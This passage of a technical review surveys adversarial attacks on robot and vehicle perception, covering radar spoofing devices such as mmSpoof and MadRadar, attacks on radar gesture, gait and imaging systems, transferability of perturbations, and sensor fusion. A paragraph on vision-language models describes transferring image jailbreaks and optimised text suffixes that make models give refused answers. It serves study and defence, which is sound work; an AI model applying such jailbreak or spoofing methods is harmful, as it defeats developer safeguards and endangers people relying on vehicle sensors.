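A spoofer that generates its own chirps has to match the radar's timing very closely. *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement with a powered device that receives the radar's chirp, shifts its frequency slightly, amplifies it and sends it back. The device is an active transmitter that works much like a repeater, although the paper calls the returned signal a reflection.

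An attacker can forge a shorter distance by shifting the frequency of the returned chirp. A delay can only make the attacker appear farther away, since a chirp cannot be sent back before it arrives. Raising the returned chirp's frequency brings it closer to that of the outgoing chirp, which reduces the difference frequency and makes the object appear nearer. Lowering it makes the object appear farther away. For a chirp that rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond, a shift of 1 megahertz changes the object's apparent distance by 5 metres.

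The same shift also changes the measured speed, because it makes the phase of the returned signal drift from chirp to chirp. Increasing the shift by 1/T, where T is the chirp period, adds a whole turn of phase per chirp and leaves the speed reading unchanged. Vennam and colleagues use this to set distance and speed separately. With a chirp period of 250 microseconds, each 1/T step is 4 kilohertz and changes the distance by only about 30 centimetres, so the attacker can choose the number of whole steps to set the distance, then add a small remainder to set the speed.

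The attacker still has to learn the radar's start frequency, chirp period and sweep rate, which the device estimates from a spectrogram of the received signal. In 100 experiments at 5 to 100 metres, the median errors were below 0.02% for the chirp period and 0.05% for the sweep rate. The device also adjusts its power, because an object that seems to be 5 metres away should return a stronger echo than one at 25 metres.

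Vennam and colleagues tested the attack outdoors on a commercial 24-gigahertz radar. With the radar on a moving car and the attacker's device on a tripod, they tried to add 30 metres to the distance and 2 metres per second to the speed. Over more than 400 measurements, the median "success rate" was 98.2% for distance and 97.3% for speed. This rate measures how closely the result matched the intended value, so the typical errors were 1.8% and 2.7%. It is not the share of attempts in which the radar detected the ghost.

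This is strong evidence that the forged measurement survives real transmission and movement. The attack's main limitation is its frequency band. Newer automotive radars work at 76 to 81 gigahertz and can sweep up to 4 gigahertz, while the team's device had to monitor only 250 megahertz, so estimating the newer radars' settings would probably take more capable equipment. The attack also cannot forge direction, because the returned signal comes from the attacker's device. Vennam and colleagues add that the attack fails if the radar changes its settings faster than the attacker can estimate them.

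### Transmitting forged chirps

Hunt and colleagues' system, MadRadar, generates its own chirps, which lets it hide real objects as well as create false ones. It starts without knowing the target radar's settings, so it observes several frames to estimate the sweep rate, chirp period and interval between frames, then predicts when the next frame will start. A prediction error of 20 nanoseconds moves a false object by 3 metres.

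MadRadar creates a false object by transmitting chirps like the radar's own. The delay of the chirps sets the object's apparent distance, and the phase change from one chirp to the next sets its apparent speed. MadRadar updates the object's position in every frame so that it moves plausibly and a tracker is more likely to accept it.

MadRadar hides an object by forging an echo at the object's distance and speed and smearing it over neighbouring cells of the range-Doppler map. The extra energy raises the radar's detection threshold around the object until the real echo no longer exceeds it. Hiding the real object while adding a false one elsewhere makes the object appear to move.

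The researchers ran their full-scale tests in simulation at 77 gigahertz. The attack successfully added a false object to over 90% of 500 frames, and 90% of those objects were within 1.28 metres of the intended distance. Hiding worked best on objects more than about 25 metres from the radar, because nearer objects returned echoes stronger than the signal from the simulated attacker 75 metres away.

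Hunt and colleagues built a physical prototype that worked at 1.5 gigahertz, because their equipment could not reach the automotive band. Its 25-megahertz bandwidth meant the radar could separate objects only if they were at least about 6 metres apart. In 90% of 100 trials, the false object appeared within 9.7 metres of the intended distance. Simulations of the same set-up predicted slightly larger distance errors than the team measured, which lends some support to the 77-gigahertz simulations. The simulations of the prototype underestimated the speed errors, which the team attributes to phase noise in the hardware.

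The team then tested the prototype on moving cars. The attacker's car drove ahead at 13 metres per second while the victim followed at 4.5 metres per second. The victim's radar failed to detect the real car and reported one approaching at about 12 metres per second. It detected the attacker's real position only after the attack ended. The team processed the victim's recordings afterwards, and no braking system was connected, so the test does not show how a car would respond.

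Timing works the same way at any carrier frequency, so the 1.5-gigahertz tests are useful evidence about predicting frames. They are much weaker evidence on whether an attacker with affordable equipment could cover a 4-gigahertz sweep, which Hunt and colleagues describe as expensive. The tests also assume that the attacker is already at the angle where the false object should appear.

*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) fills part of this gap. It claims the first truly wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars at 76 to 78 gigahertz, including attacks that add several false objects at chosen angles and attacks that use specially designed noise to hide real ones. The last claim conflicts with Hunt and colleagues' statement that nobody had previously made a radar miss a real object. Testers should not take the lack of a 77-gigahertz MadRadar prototype as evidence that production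 radars are safe.

The risk extends beyond cars. In Duke University's *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*, Miroslav Pajic, one of MadRadar's developers, describes radar as the way to build affordable drones that can explore dark environments. Such a drone might have no camera image clear enough to reveal that a radar echo is false.

### Objects that change the reflection

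A metal corner reflector returns a strong echo, and absorbing material returns a weak one. Both work without power or any prediction of the radar's timing. An ordinary reflector returns an echo from its real position, so the measurement is correct and any error comes from how it is interpreted. Covering an object with an absorber can instead remove the information that any recogniser would need.

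Engineered tags give attackers more control. MetaWave, a 2023 attack, uses tags made with metamaterials, structures designed to change how radio waves reflect. Hunt and colleagues note that each tag suits only one attack goal, radar configuration and environment, and that once placed, it cannot change the false object's position. The attacker therefore needs detailed knowledge beforehand, but does not need precise timing during the attack.

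*TileMask* (2023) uses passive reflection to attack learned object detectors for automotive radar. The attack depends on how the network responds to the reflections, so it is closer to an adversarial patch than to MadRadar. The same was true of the simulated corner reflectors in the RAND study, which misled the detector when placed at the centre of vehicles but not at random locations.

A tester should use an unoptimised object as a control and run the radar's ordinary detection algorithm alongside the learned one. If both fail, the object has probably changed the measurement. If only the learned detector fails, the fault is in the model, and the attack must transfer to other detectors to threaten other vehicles.

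### Learned recognition of gestures and gaits

Home robots and smart-home systems can use low-power radar to recognise gestures without a camera. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) tests attacks on networks that distinguish six hand gestures, such as swiping left and giving a thumbs-up. It uses 2,347 recordings of nine people. The networks process each recording as a sequence of 50 range-Doppler maps, much like a short video.

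Every attack had to make the network report one chosen gesture. The team compared a small convolutional network with about 647,000 parameters and a larger one, ResNeXt, with 8.1 million. They also split the people into two groups to test attackers whose recordings come from people outside the victim's training data. The table shows how often an iterative version of FGSM succeeded.

| What the attacker knows | Perturbation computed on the small network | Perturbation computed on the large network |
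|---|---|---|
| The victim model itself | 100% | 100% |
| Its architecture, but not its training data | 79% | 35% |
| Its training data, but not its architecture | 35% | 28% |
| Neither | 30% | 19% |

The perturbations were small. In successful attacks, the largest change to any pixel was typically between one and three steps out of 255. But white-box success is clearly weak evidence of how an attack will perform on another network. The lowest rates should also be compared with chance, since a network that always gave a random wrong answer would output the attacker's chosen gesture in a fifth of cases. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to the time limit they placed on computing each perturbation, so an attacker with more time might do better.

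They then removed the time pressure by preparing part of the input in advance. Recordings shorter than 50 frames need filler frames to reach the fixed length, and they perturbed only those, leaving the gesture unchanged. With white-box access, this succeeded in 84% of cases on the small network and 74% on the large one. When the architecture and training data both differed, it succeeded in 41% and 25%, more often than the ordinary attack, though with larger perturbations. Long gestures such as drumming were harder to attack because their recordings contain little or no filler.

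The prepared filler works on many recordings, like a universal perturbation. *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (2023) similarly aims for one perturbation that makes a model output the attacker's chosen activity across many samples.

An attacker with a transmitter could not use the filler attack, because software adds the filler after the radar has finished recording. The threat model assumes that the attacker can alter frames as the system creates them, while it sends them to a server, or just before the network processes them. Someone with that access could probably replace the whole recording. The results therefore help measure the networks' weaknesses and how well attacks transfer between them, but they are weak evidence about attacks from across the room.

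Gait recognition poses a harder version of the transfer problem. A walking person's torso produces one main frequency shift in the radar echo, and their swinging arms and legs produce smaller shifts around it, known as micro-Doppler. A network can identify the person from the pattern these shifts form in a spectrogram. Yang and Yang (2026) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* that attacks designed for photographs ignore the structure of these patterns, and so work poorly when the attacker wants an unknown model to output a specific wrong identity.

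Targeted attacks on gait recognition are hard to transfer between models because people's gaits are so similar. A perturbation that changes one model's answer from Alice to Bob may change another's from Alice to Carol. Yang and Yang's method uses the relationships between classes to keep the perturbation directed at the chosen identity. It also adaptively crops the spectrogram around the small regions that carry most of the identifying information, so that the perturbation affects features that several models share.

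In a comparison with seven other black-box targeted attacks on seven network architectures, the method raised the success rate over the best of them by about 7% on a gait dataset and 4% on a dataset of people performing several actions. These figures are improvements over another attack, not success rates. They were also measured on perturbed spectrograms, so to carry out the attack physically, someone would need to transmit a signal, or move in a way, that adds the same pattern to the echo.

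### Attacks on millimetre-wave images

Vennam and colleagues expected high-resolution imaging radars to distinguish their ghost objects from real ones. Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, challenge the general idea that higher resolution protects against attacks. They study short-range scanners like those that screen airport passengers, so their results do not directly apply to automotive imaging radar.

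The scanner moves a radar across a flat area and combines the echoes into a detailed image. In one set-up, the area is 25 centimetres square, and the radar measures at 31,250 positions. At each position, the attacker adds a forged echo with a chosen strength and phase. Because every step from echoes to image is differentiable, the attacker can use gradient descent to find the strengths and phases that produce a desired image, such as a blank one or a different object.

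This method uses the same mathematics as an adversarial example, but its forged echoes change the image before any classifier receives it. Even a perfect classifier would find no weapon in a convincingly blank image. Five of the ten image-reconstruction algorithms that Dorje and colleagues tested use no deep learning. An attack is therefore not an adversarial example in the strict sense just because it uses gradient-based optimisation.

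To hide objects from the five classical algorithms, the attack needed on average 0.23 times the power of the scanner's signal. Against the five learned algorithms, it needed 4.6 times the scanner's power and still worked less well. A further test limited the attacker to a tenth of the scanner's power, a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 decibels, and compared images using a structural similarity score, where 1 means identical. For the classical algorithms, the attacked images scored 0.74 on average against the blank image the attacker wanted and 0.19 against the true image. For the learned algorithms, the scores were 0.17 and 0.59, so the object largely remained in the images.

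The comparison does not show that learned reconstruction is safer. Three of the five learned algorithms worked only on simulated radar data, and the team also trained the other two on simulated data. The attack might also have found poor solutions against the learned algorithms because their gradients are harder to follow. Random forged echoes also produced blank images, but the team tested them at ten times the scanner's power, so this test cannot replace a random control at the same power as the optimised attack.

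Dorje and colleagues also assume the attacker knows a lot about the scanner, including its positions, timing and received signals. They argue that an attacker could learn much of this by installing an identical scanner. They collected about 40,000 real attack waveforms at 76 to 81 gigahertz, using one radar as the scanner and another as the attacker, but simulated the attacks by combining these measurements in software.

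According to the study, inexpensive millimetre-wave radars cannot synchronise closely enough for a live attack, and a single scan can take hours. Many attempts to record even one usable attack waveform failed for lack of synchronisation. The measured waveforms make the simulation more realistic than one based on an ideal radar, but the experiments did not involve keeping thousands of forged echoes aligned during a live scan.

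## Transfer from one model to another

A perturbation that fools one model may not fool another. Ozbulak and colleagues' gesture attacks lost most of their success on an unfamiliar network, while Ma and colleagues' attack on device fingerprints still worked on one. Transfer matters to attackers who cannot obtain the victim model, and to designers who add a second model hoping it will be right when the main one is wrong. The experiments below all add the perturbation in software, so printing and transmission do not affect the results.

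### Why two models make the same mistake

One explanation for transfer is that models learn some of the same non-robust features, the fine patterns that predict a label well but vanish under small changes. An attacker who forges one of these patterns misleads two models if both rely on it.

Judging by the experiments described earlier, a network's architecture influences which patterns it learns. In the RAND test on CIFAR-10, an attacker with the victim's training data and one who knew only its architecture did almost equally well. On Ozbulak and colleagues' small network, the attacker who knew the architecture did far better. If shared training data alone produced shared features, the attacker with the data should have done much better in both experiments.

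Another explanation concerns decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where a model's label changes. If the surrogate and victim have a boundary in nearly the same place, an input well past the surrogate's will usually be past the victim's too, but an input that has barely crossed the surrogate's may still be on the correct side of the victim's. Attacks that minimize the perturbation should therefore transfer worse than attacks that use the full perturbation limit.

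The third explanation is narrower but allows a calculation. The attacker raises the surrogate's loss by following its gradient. If the victim's gradient points in a similar direction, the same step also raises the victim's loss.

### How much of the effect carries over

The calculation uses the linear approximation behind FGSM. Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the input, and g_v the gradient of the victim's loss. A small perturbation δ changes the victim's loss by about δ · g_v. Suppose the limit applies to the total size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, which for radio is a limit on energy. The attacker uses the whole limit in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest, so δ = ε g_s/‖g_s‖. The victim's loss then rises by

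$$\Delta L_v \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_v}{\lVert g_s \rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_v \rVert \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The rise is the limit, times the size of the victim's gradient, times the cosine. With white-box access, the attacker would use g_v itself and the cosine would be 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that carries over.

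With a cosine of 0.2, a fifth of the effect carries over. Recovering the full effect takes five times the amplitude, or 25 times the power, an increase of about 14 decibels. If a white-box attack works at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 24 decibels, the transferred attack needs a ratio of 10 decibels.

A perturbation with a cosine of 0.2 to the target model's gradient is still much more effective than random noise. With n inputs, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√n with any given gradient. For a radio classifier with 256 inputs, that is 0.06, so the surrogate's perturbation has about three times the effect of noise, an advantage of 10 decibels. A 224-by-224 colour image has about 150,000 inputs, so the same cosine gives nearly 80 times the effect of noise. Poor alignment between models therefore removes much more of a radio attacker's advantage over plain jamming than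 of an image attacker's advantage over random noise.

Under a per-pixel limit, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. The effect on the victim depends on how often those signs match the signs of the victim's gradient, with each input value weighted by the size of the victim's gradient there. If the weighted share that matches is p, the attack has 2p − 1 times its white-box effect, so 60% agreement gives a fifth of that effect.

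A transferred attack that keeps a fifth of the white-box attack's effect on the loss can have a success rate well above or below a fifth of the white-box rate. Suppose the victim gives a wrong answer once its loss rises by 1. At a generous perturbation limit, a white-box attack might raise the loss by 10, so the transferred attack raises it by 2 and succeeds. At a tighter limit, the white-box attack might raise the loss by 4, so the transferred attack raises it by only 0.8 and fails. The same surrogate can thus seem perfect at one limit and useless at another, which is a good reason to test several.

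Over the air, the channel's phase shift reduces the effect further. If it rotates the perturbation by 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.2 leaves about a tenth of the white-box effect. The formula holds only while the perturbation is small enough for the gradients to stay roughly constant. The cosine also varies from input to input, and when it is negative, the perturbation lowers the victim's loss.

### Methods that raise transfer

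Taking more steps to compute an attack makes it stronger against the surrogate, the model it is computed on, but can make it weaker against other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred attacks and ran them under the same conditions. For most of the comparison, they computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network (CNN), for 1,000 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. Iterative FGSM, which takes ten small steps, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images. On average, it fooled three other CNNs only 29% of the time, while single-step FGSM fooled them 45% of the time.

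The table shows how often some of these attacks succeeded on models that were not used to create them. These models were three other CNNs and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Unlike the review's averages, those in the table leave out ResNet-50.

| Attack | What it does | Other CNNs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One full-size step | 45% | 16% |
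| Iterative FGSM | Ten small steps | 29% | 12% |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum | 50% | 23% |
| DIM | Resizes and pads the image at random | 65% | 41% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks of the image | 94% | 77% |
| OPS | Combines many transformations with random changes | 99% | 95% |
| FIA | Suppresses features that matter to the surrogate | 59% | 25% |
| BFA | Separates shared features from the surrogate's own | 90% | 74% |
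| MEF | Looks for a flat region of high loss | 94% | 82% |

Iterative attacks overfit. Each step follows the surrogate's gradient at the latest point, including local irregularities that other models do not share, and ten such steps add up to a direction that suits only the surrogate. Momentum reduces this by keeping a running total of past gradients:

$$m^{t+1} = \mu\, m^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x^t) \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(m^{t+1})\big)$$

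Here m is the running total and μ sets how much of it each step keeps. Directions that recur across steps build up, while those that keep reversing cancel out.

Input transformations apply the same idea to the image. They follow the procedure of expectation over transformation, but to prevent overfitting to a model instead of a camera view. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compares transformations by attacking ConViT, a vision transformer, with perturbations computed on ResNet-50. Momentum alone succeeded 13.7% of the time. Random elastic distortions raised this to 23.0%, and changes of perspective, as if the camera had moved, raised it to 49.3%. The full method fooled three other CNNs at least 98% of the time and four transformers between 54% and 82% of the time.

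Liang and colleagues applied the perspective changes only digitally and did not print any perturbations, so their results concern only transfer to other models and do not show whether the perturbations would work against a moving robot.

Feature-level losses are computed from the model's intermediate layers instead of its final answer, though the attacker still changes only pixels. FIA estimates which intermediate features matter most by averaging gradients over randomly masked copies of the image, then suppresses those features. It did little better than momentum against transformers. BFA, which tries to attack only the features that the surrogate shares with other models, did about three times as well as FIA. This fits the shared-features explanation, although the attacks also differ in other ways.

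MEF's results fit the idea that models have similar but slightly displaced loss surfaces. If the attacker stops on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss, even a small displacement means the victim's peak is somewhere else, but on a broad plateau the same displacement matters less.

### Ensembles of surrogates

Attacking several surrogates at once keeps the directions they have in common. The cosine formula shows how much this can help. Suppose the gradients of any two models, including the victim, have a cosine of c. If the attacker scales the gradients of m surrogates to equal length and adds them, the cosine between the sum and the victim's gradient is

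$$\cos\theta_m = \frac{\sqrt{m}\; c}{\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\,c}}$$

With c = 0.2, using four surrogates raises the cosine from 0.2 to 0.32, so the attacker needs 4 decibels less power. Adding more surrogates cannot raise the cosine above √0.2, or 0.45, so the attack still needs at least 7 decibels more power than it would with white-box access. These numbers are only a guide, because real surrogates are not equally different from one another, and near-copies of one model add little.

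In the 2026 benchmark, attacks that averaged equally over four CNN surrogates fooled the four transformers 54% of the time, compared with 23% for attacks using ResNet-50 alone. On the transformers, the adaptive methods SVRE and AdaEA also scored 54%, SMER scored 55%, and CWA scored 40%. These results do not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that methods which adjust the weight of each surrogate outperform equal averaging. The one clear improvement came from MBA, which scored 71% and draws many variants of a surrogate from a range of plausible parameter settings.

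### What remains under equal conditions

The benchmark shows progress since momentum was introduced, though less steady than the individual papers imply. Several newer gradient methods did worse than an older one, VMI-FGSM, and some input transformations did worse than an early ensemble of resized copies. Wang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to unfair comparisons, such as testing a new input transformation only against gradient methods. Many of the strongest attacks also compute gradients for numerous copies of each image. Liang and colleagues note that OPS, which had the highest scores in the table, takes significantly more computation than attacks with a single transformation.

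The two 2026 papers also report different success rates for the same attack. Both teams ran MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 with the same per-pixel limit, apparently on the same 1,000 photographs. Wang and colleagues report 53% on MobileNet-v2 and 37% on Inception-v3, while Liang and colleagues report 83% and 53%. The image sizes and step sizes differed, and Wang and colleagues warn that the choice of pretrained weights also matters. Testers should therefore rerun the baseline attack on their own models rather than rely on published success rates.

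The benchmark reports the error rate under attack as the success rate. One victim model, trained on adversarial examples, misclassified about 40% of the images even under iterative FGSM, which hardly transfers to other models, so most of those errors probably have nothing to do with the attack. The benchmark also allows perturbations of up to 16 intensity levels, twice the common limit of 8, which gives the attacker 6 decibels more power.

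An untargeted attack that succeeds may be harmless to a robot if the model only mistakes one breed of dog for another. Targeted attacks transfer much less well. Those made with four CNN surrogates and plain averaging produced the chosen label on fewer than 1% of images for each of the four transformers. L2T, which searches for the best combination of transformations, reached 74% on the transformers with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, so transferring a chosen label is difficult but possible.

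The Robust Feature Coverage Attack's performance depended heavily on the test conditions. It did best in its developers' own tests, but in the benchmark it succeeded at least 98% of the time only on three CNNs, which were evidently its surrogates. It succeeded 5.9% of the time on a fourth CNN and at most 10.6% on the transformers. Wang and colleagues suggest that its design favours physical robustness over transfer between models. The benchmark's tight per-pixel limit may also have lowered its success rate.

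Some studies test perturbations as floating-point numbers that ordinary image files cannot store exactly. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the attacked images as ordinary files before testing transfer.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Some attackers can change the input itself and also the numbers inside a network that represent the input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on the input can transfer between models, but attacks on the representation transfer only if the models' representations are aligned.

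Their proof uses two models that give the same output for every input. The first model computes a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and outputs the weighted sum w · φ(x). The second model uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so any change to the input does the same harm to both models. But if the attacker adds δ directly to the representation, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ).

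Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation. For the attack that works best on the first model, the share of the harm that carries over is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This cosine averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√H. With 512 numbers in the representation, the typical size is about 0.04, and the probability that the cosine reaches 0.2 in either direction is below 1 in 13,000. Half the time, the attack pushes the second model's output in the opposite direction from the one the attacker wants.

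Researchers tested transfer across ten copies of ResNet18 that differed only in their random training seed. Universal perturbations of the input worked about as well on unseen copies as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of inner layers transferred far worse, with some exceptions at the first layer, where the representations may have diverged least. However, the input perturbations were allowed to be large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest limit was eight times the common 8/255.

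The proof covers an extreme case, since real models never agree on every input and their representations do not differ by a purely random rotation. It does explain why feature-level losses can transfer. These losses measure the attack's progress inside the surrogate, but the attacker still delivers the perturbation, such as a sticker or a radio waveform, through the input.

The argument is harder to apply to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Two earlier studies had failed to transfer image jailbreaks, which are images that make a model give answers its developers trained it to refuse, between such models. Gupta and colleagues explain the failure by treating the image as a change to the language model's internal activations, because the vision encoder converts it into numbers that go straight into the language model. They found that image jailbreaks could transfer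 when the models' representations were similar enough. This explanation is plausible, but it treats an image as an input for one kind of model and as a representation for another, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

### Shared vision encoders

Many models use the same vision encoder, which avoids the problem of misaligned representations. In the common LLaVA design, an image passes through an encoder such as CLIP, a small projection layer converts the result, and a language model writes the answer. Training then adjusts the projection layer and the language model but not the encoder, so two systems with the same encoder compute the same features from the same image. A perturbation that shifts those features in one system shifts them by the same amount in the other, and only the later layers can respond differently.

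Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, provide evidence that most of the damage occurs in the encoder. Their attacks compute gradients through the entire model, including the language model, yet they found that the perturbation corrupts the visual features before the language model receives them. Randomly transforming the image at run time, in ways the attacker did not know, raised an ordinary model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models built to be robust. Adversarial training made a model with a standard CLIP encoder perform worse, both with and without an attack, but it helped when the encoder was already robust.

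This is indirect evidence about transfer, because damage to the encoder's features does not guarantee that every language model attached to it will fail. It does suggest that systems with the same encoder are exposed to the same image perturbations, even if their language models differ. The effect is probably strongest when the attacker only wants a wrong answer, since badly distorted features can mislead any later layer. To force a particular answer, the attacker must also predict how the projection layer and the language model will use the distorted features, which varies between systems.

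Text attacks show the reverse pattern. Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes against two vision-language models at a time and tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign of better transfer to models that shared a language model with the ones attacked. The vision component made little or no difference, as expected in a test without images. An attack seems to transfer best between systems that share the component that processes the attacked input. Vision-language-action models also build on pretrained encoders, which raises the question of whether attacks transfer better between robot policies that share an encoder.

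### Radio classifiers and signal representations

Adversarial perturbations of radio signals can transfer from a neural network to other kinds of classifier. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, Usama, Asim and colleagues (2019) computed perturbations on a neural network and tested them on eight other classifiers, including nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a random forest. All nine classifiers took the same 256 I/Q values as input and chose among eight digital modulations. The accuracy of all nine fell, and the team describes the conventional classifiers as equally vulnerable.

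This result is a problem for the gradient explanation. A decision tree compares individual inputs with fixed thresholds, so a small enough perturbation does not change its output, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. By the cosine formula, an attack on a tree should have no effect. Similar decision boundaries offer a better explanation, because an input can cross a threshold whether or not there is a gradient leading to it. However, Usama and colleagues report neither the size of their perturbations nor a control with random noise of equal power, so the conventional classifiers may simply have been fragile.

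Changing how a receiver represents the signal seems to hinder transfer. In *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries*, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2020) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, one on I/Q samples over time and the other on the signal's frequency components. Before any attack, both CNNs were about 99% accurate on four modulations. An FGSM perturbation computed on the I/Q network cut its accuracy to 23.6%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but left the frequency network at 76.8%. With an iterative attack, the I/Q network's accuracy was 20.6% and the frequency network's was 73.5%.

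*A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (Sahay, Brinton and Love, 2021) reports tests of transfer in both directions and on a second dataset. The table shows accuracy on the second dataset at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 8 decibels. Without an attack, every network was at least 98.5% accurate.

| Architecture | FGSM on I/Q network: I/Q accuracy | FGSM on I/Q network: frequency accuracy | Iterative attack on frequency network: frequency accuracy | Iterative attack on frequency network: I/Q accuracy |
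|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 52% | 71% | 43% | 64% |
| Convolutional | 44% | 87% | 62% | 74% |
| Recurrent | 54% | 86% | 68% | 75% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 26% | 40% | 15% | 63% |

In every row, the attack did less damage to the network with the other representation. The size of the difference varied greatly, though, and the combined network's frequency version still fell to 40%. Sahay and colleagues also saw less transfer between architectures, by an amount that depended on the dataset. They did not test random noise of equal power, so ordinary interference might explain some of the remaining damage. They also left out the attacker's channel.

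Sahay and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to a gradient mismatch, which is a low cosine in the formula. The discrete Fourier transform that produces the frequency representation is fully reversible, so the representation itself is not an obstacle. An attacker who knows that the receiver uses frequency components can compute the gradient through the transform and send the resulting waveform at the same power. Gazit and colleagues did something similar through a spectrogram when they attacked drone detectors.

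An attacker can also target both networks at once, which neither paper tests. If the two gradients have equal size and a cosine of 0, a perturbation halfway between them has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with each. Restoring the full white-box effect on both takes √2 times the amplitude, or 3 decibels more power. Any similarity between the gradients reduces the extra power needed. Two networks with different representations therefore offer good protection against an attacker who knows about only one of them, but little against one who has good surrogates for both.

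The radio attacks were also basic. Iterative FGSM transferred poorly on images too, and adding momentum, input transformations and ensembles improved transfer considerably. Poor transfer between signal representations is evidence only about simple attacks until someone tests comparable methods on radio.

### One model for a fleet, another as a backup

If every robot in a fleet runs the same model with the same parameters, there is no transfer gap between them. Someone who extracts the parameters from one stolen robot has white-box access to the model on all the others. A patch that works on one robot may still fail on another because of differences in cameras, mounting and lighting.

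Retraining the same architecture with a new random seed for each robot would not do much to stop attacks from transferring, judging by the ten ResNet18 copies. Training on different data might help more, as it did against Gazit and colleagues' attack on drone detectors, but such an attack could become effective again at higher power.

A backup with a different architecture is a better choice, but testing it with only a weak attack could make it look more independent than it is. In the benchmark, when the main model is ResNet-50, 23% of the images attacked with MI-FGSM would fool an average transformer used as the backup, compared with 95% for OPS. A backup that shares the main model's pretrained encoder is even less independent, even if the layers above the encoder differ.

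Multiplying the two models' failure rates gives their joint failure rate only if the failures are independent. When each model fails on 10% of attacked inputs, for example, both fail on 1% if the failures are independent and on 10% if they coincide. Only a direct count of joint failures can distinguish these cases, and it has to include perturbations optimised against both models together. The tester should also count missed pedestrians and false detections separately. If a robot stops whenever either model reports a pedestrian, an attacker has to fool both models to hide someone, but only one to cause a needless stop.

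## Attacks on systems that combine several sensors

A backup model that processes the same camera image as the main one may fail on the same perturbation. A second type of sensor should offer more protection, because a sticker that misleads a camera barely changes a radar echo. Sensor fusion combines several sensors' data, features or decisions into one estimate, and engineers often count on it for security as well as accuracy. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the underlying assumption that if an attacker cannot mislead every sensor at once, there is always some way to combine them that relies on the unaffected ones.

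Combining sensors, known as fusion, can fail to protect a robot in two ways. An attacker may mislead all the sensors together, or the robot's software may combine their data in a way that lets one misled sensor decide the result. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on the perception of road vehicles. About a third of these studies propose fusion as a defence, often with no evidence that it would stop the attack, and only six attack the fusion stage itself.

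Much of the evidence concerns lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in space. Lidar uses light, not radio waves, so these results are only indirect evidence about systems that pair a camera with a radar.

### Early, middle and late fusion

Early fusion combines raw sensor data, or lightly processed features, before a network interprets them. For example, software can project radar points onto the camera image and give them to the network as an extra channel alongside red, green and blue. This requires knowing precisely where each sensor sits on the vehicle.

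In middle fusion, a separate network for each sensor turns its data into features, and later layers combine them. Many recent systems convert both sets of features to a shared top-down map of the ground so that features from the same place line up.

With late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software combines the results. A typical rule projects a lidar box onto the camera image and, if it overlaps a camera box enough, treats the two as one object. Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, use hand-written rules of this kind. According to Cao and colleagues, such rules are easier to debug than a learned fusion network, and engineers can swap one detector without retraining the other.

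*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) also describes cascaded fusion, in which one sensor's detections mark regions of interest and the other sensors' networks examine only those regions. If the first sensor misses an object, the other networks may never examine the area that contains it.

In late fusion with separate detectors, a change to the camera image can directly affect only the camera's own list of objects. In early and middle fusion, the final layers receive a mixture of camera and radar information, so a change to the image can alter how the network uses unaltered radar data. An attacker with white-box access can also compute the gradient of the fused output with respect to the image alone.

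Papers label types of sensor fusion inconsistently. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "late fusion" for a model that joins camera and radar features after separate encoders. Zhu and colleagues would call this feature-level fusion and use "decision-level" only for combining finished detections. A test report should therefore state what the system combines and at what point.

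### What happens when the sensors disagree

Suppose a robot has a camera and a radar with separate detectors, and each misses a pedestrian 10% of the time. An attacker's patch raises the camera's miss rate to 90%. The table shows how often the robot misses the pedestrian under two simple rules for combining the detectors' outputs, if the sensors' errors are independent.

| Situation | Camera misses | Radar misses | Robot accepts either sensor's detection | Robot requires both |
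|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% |
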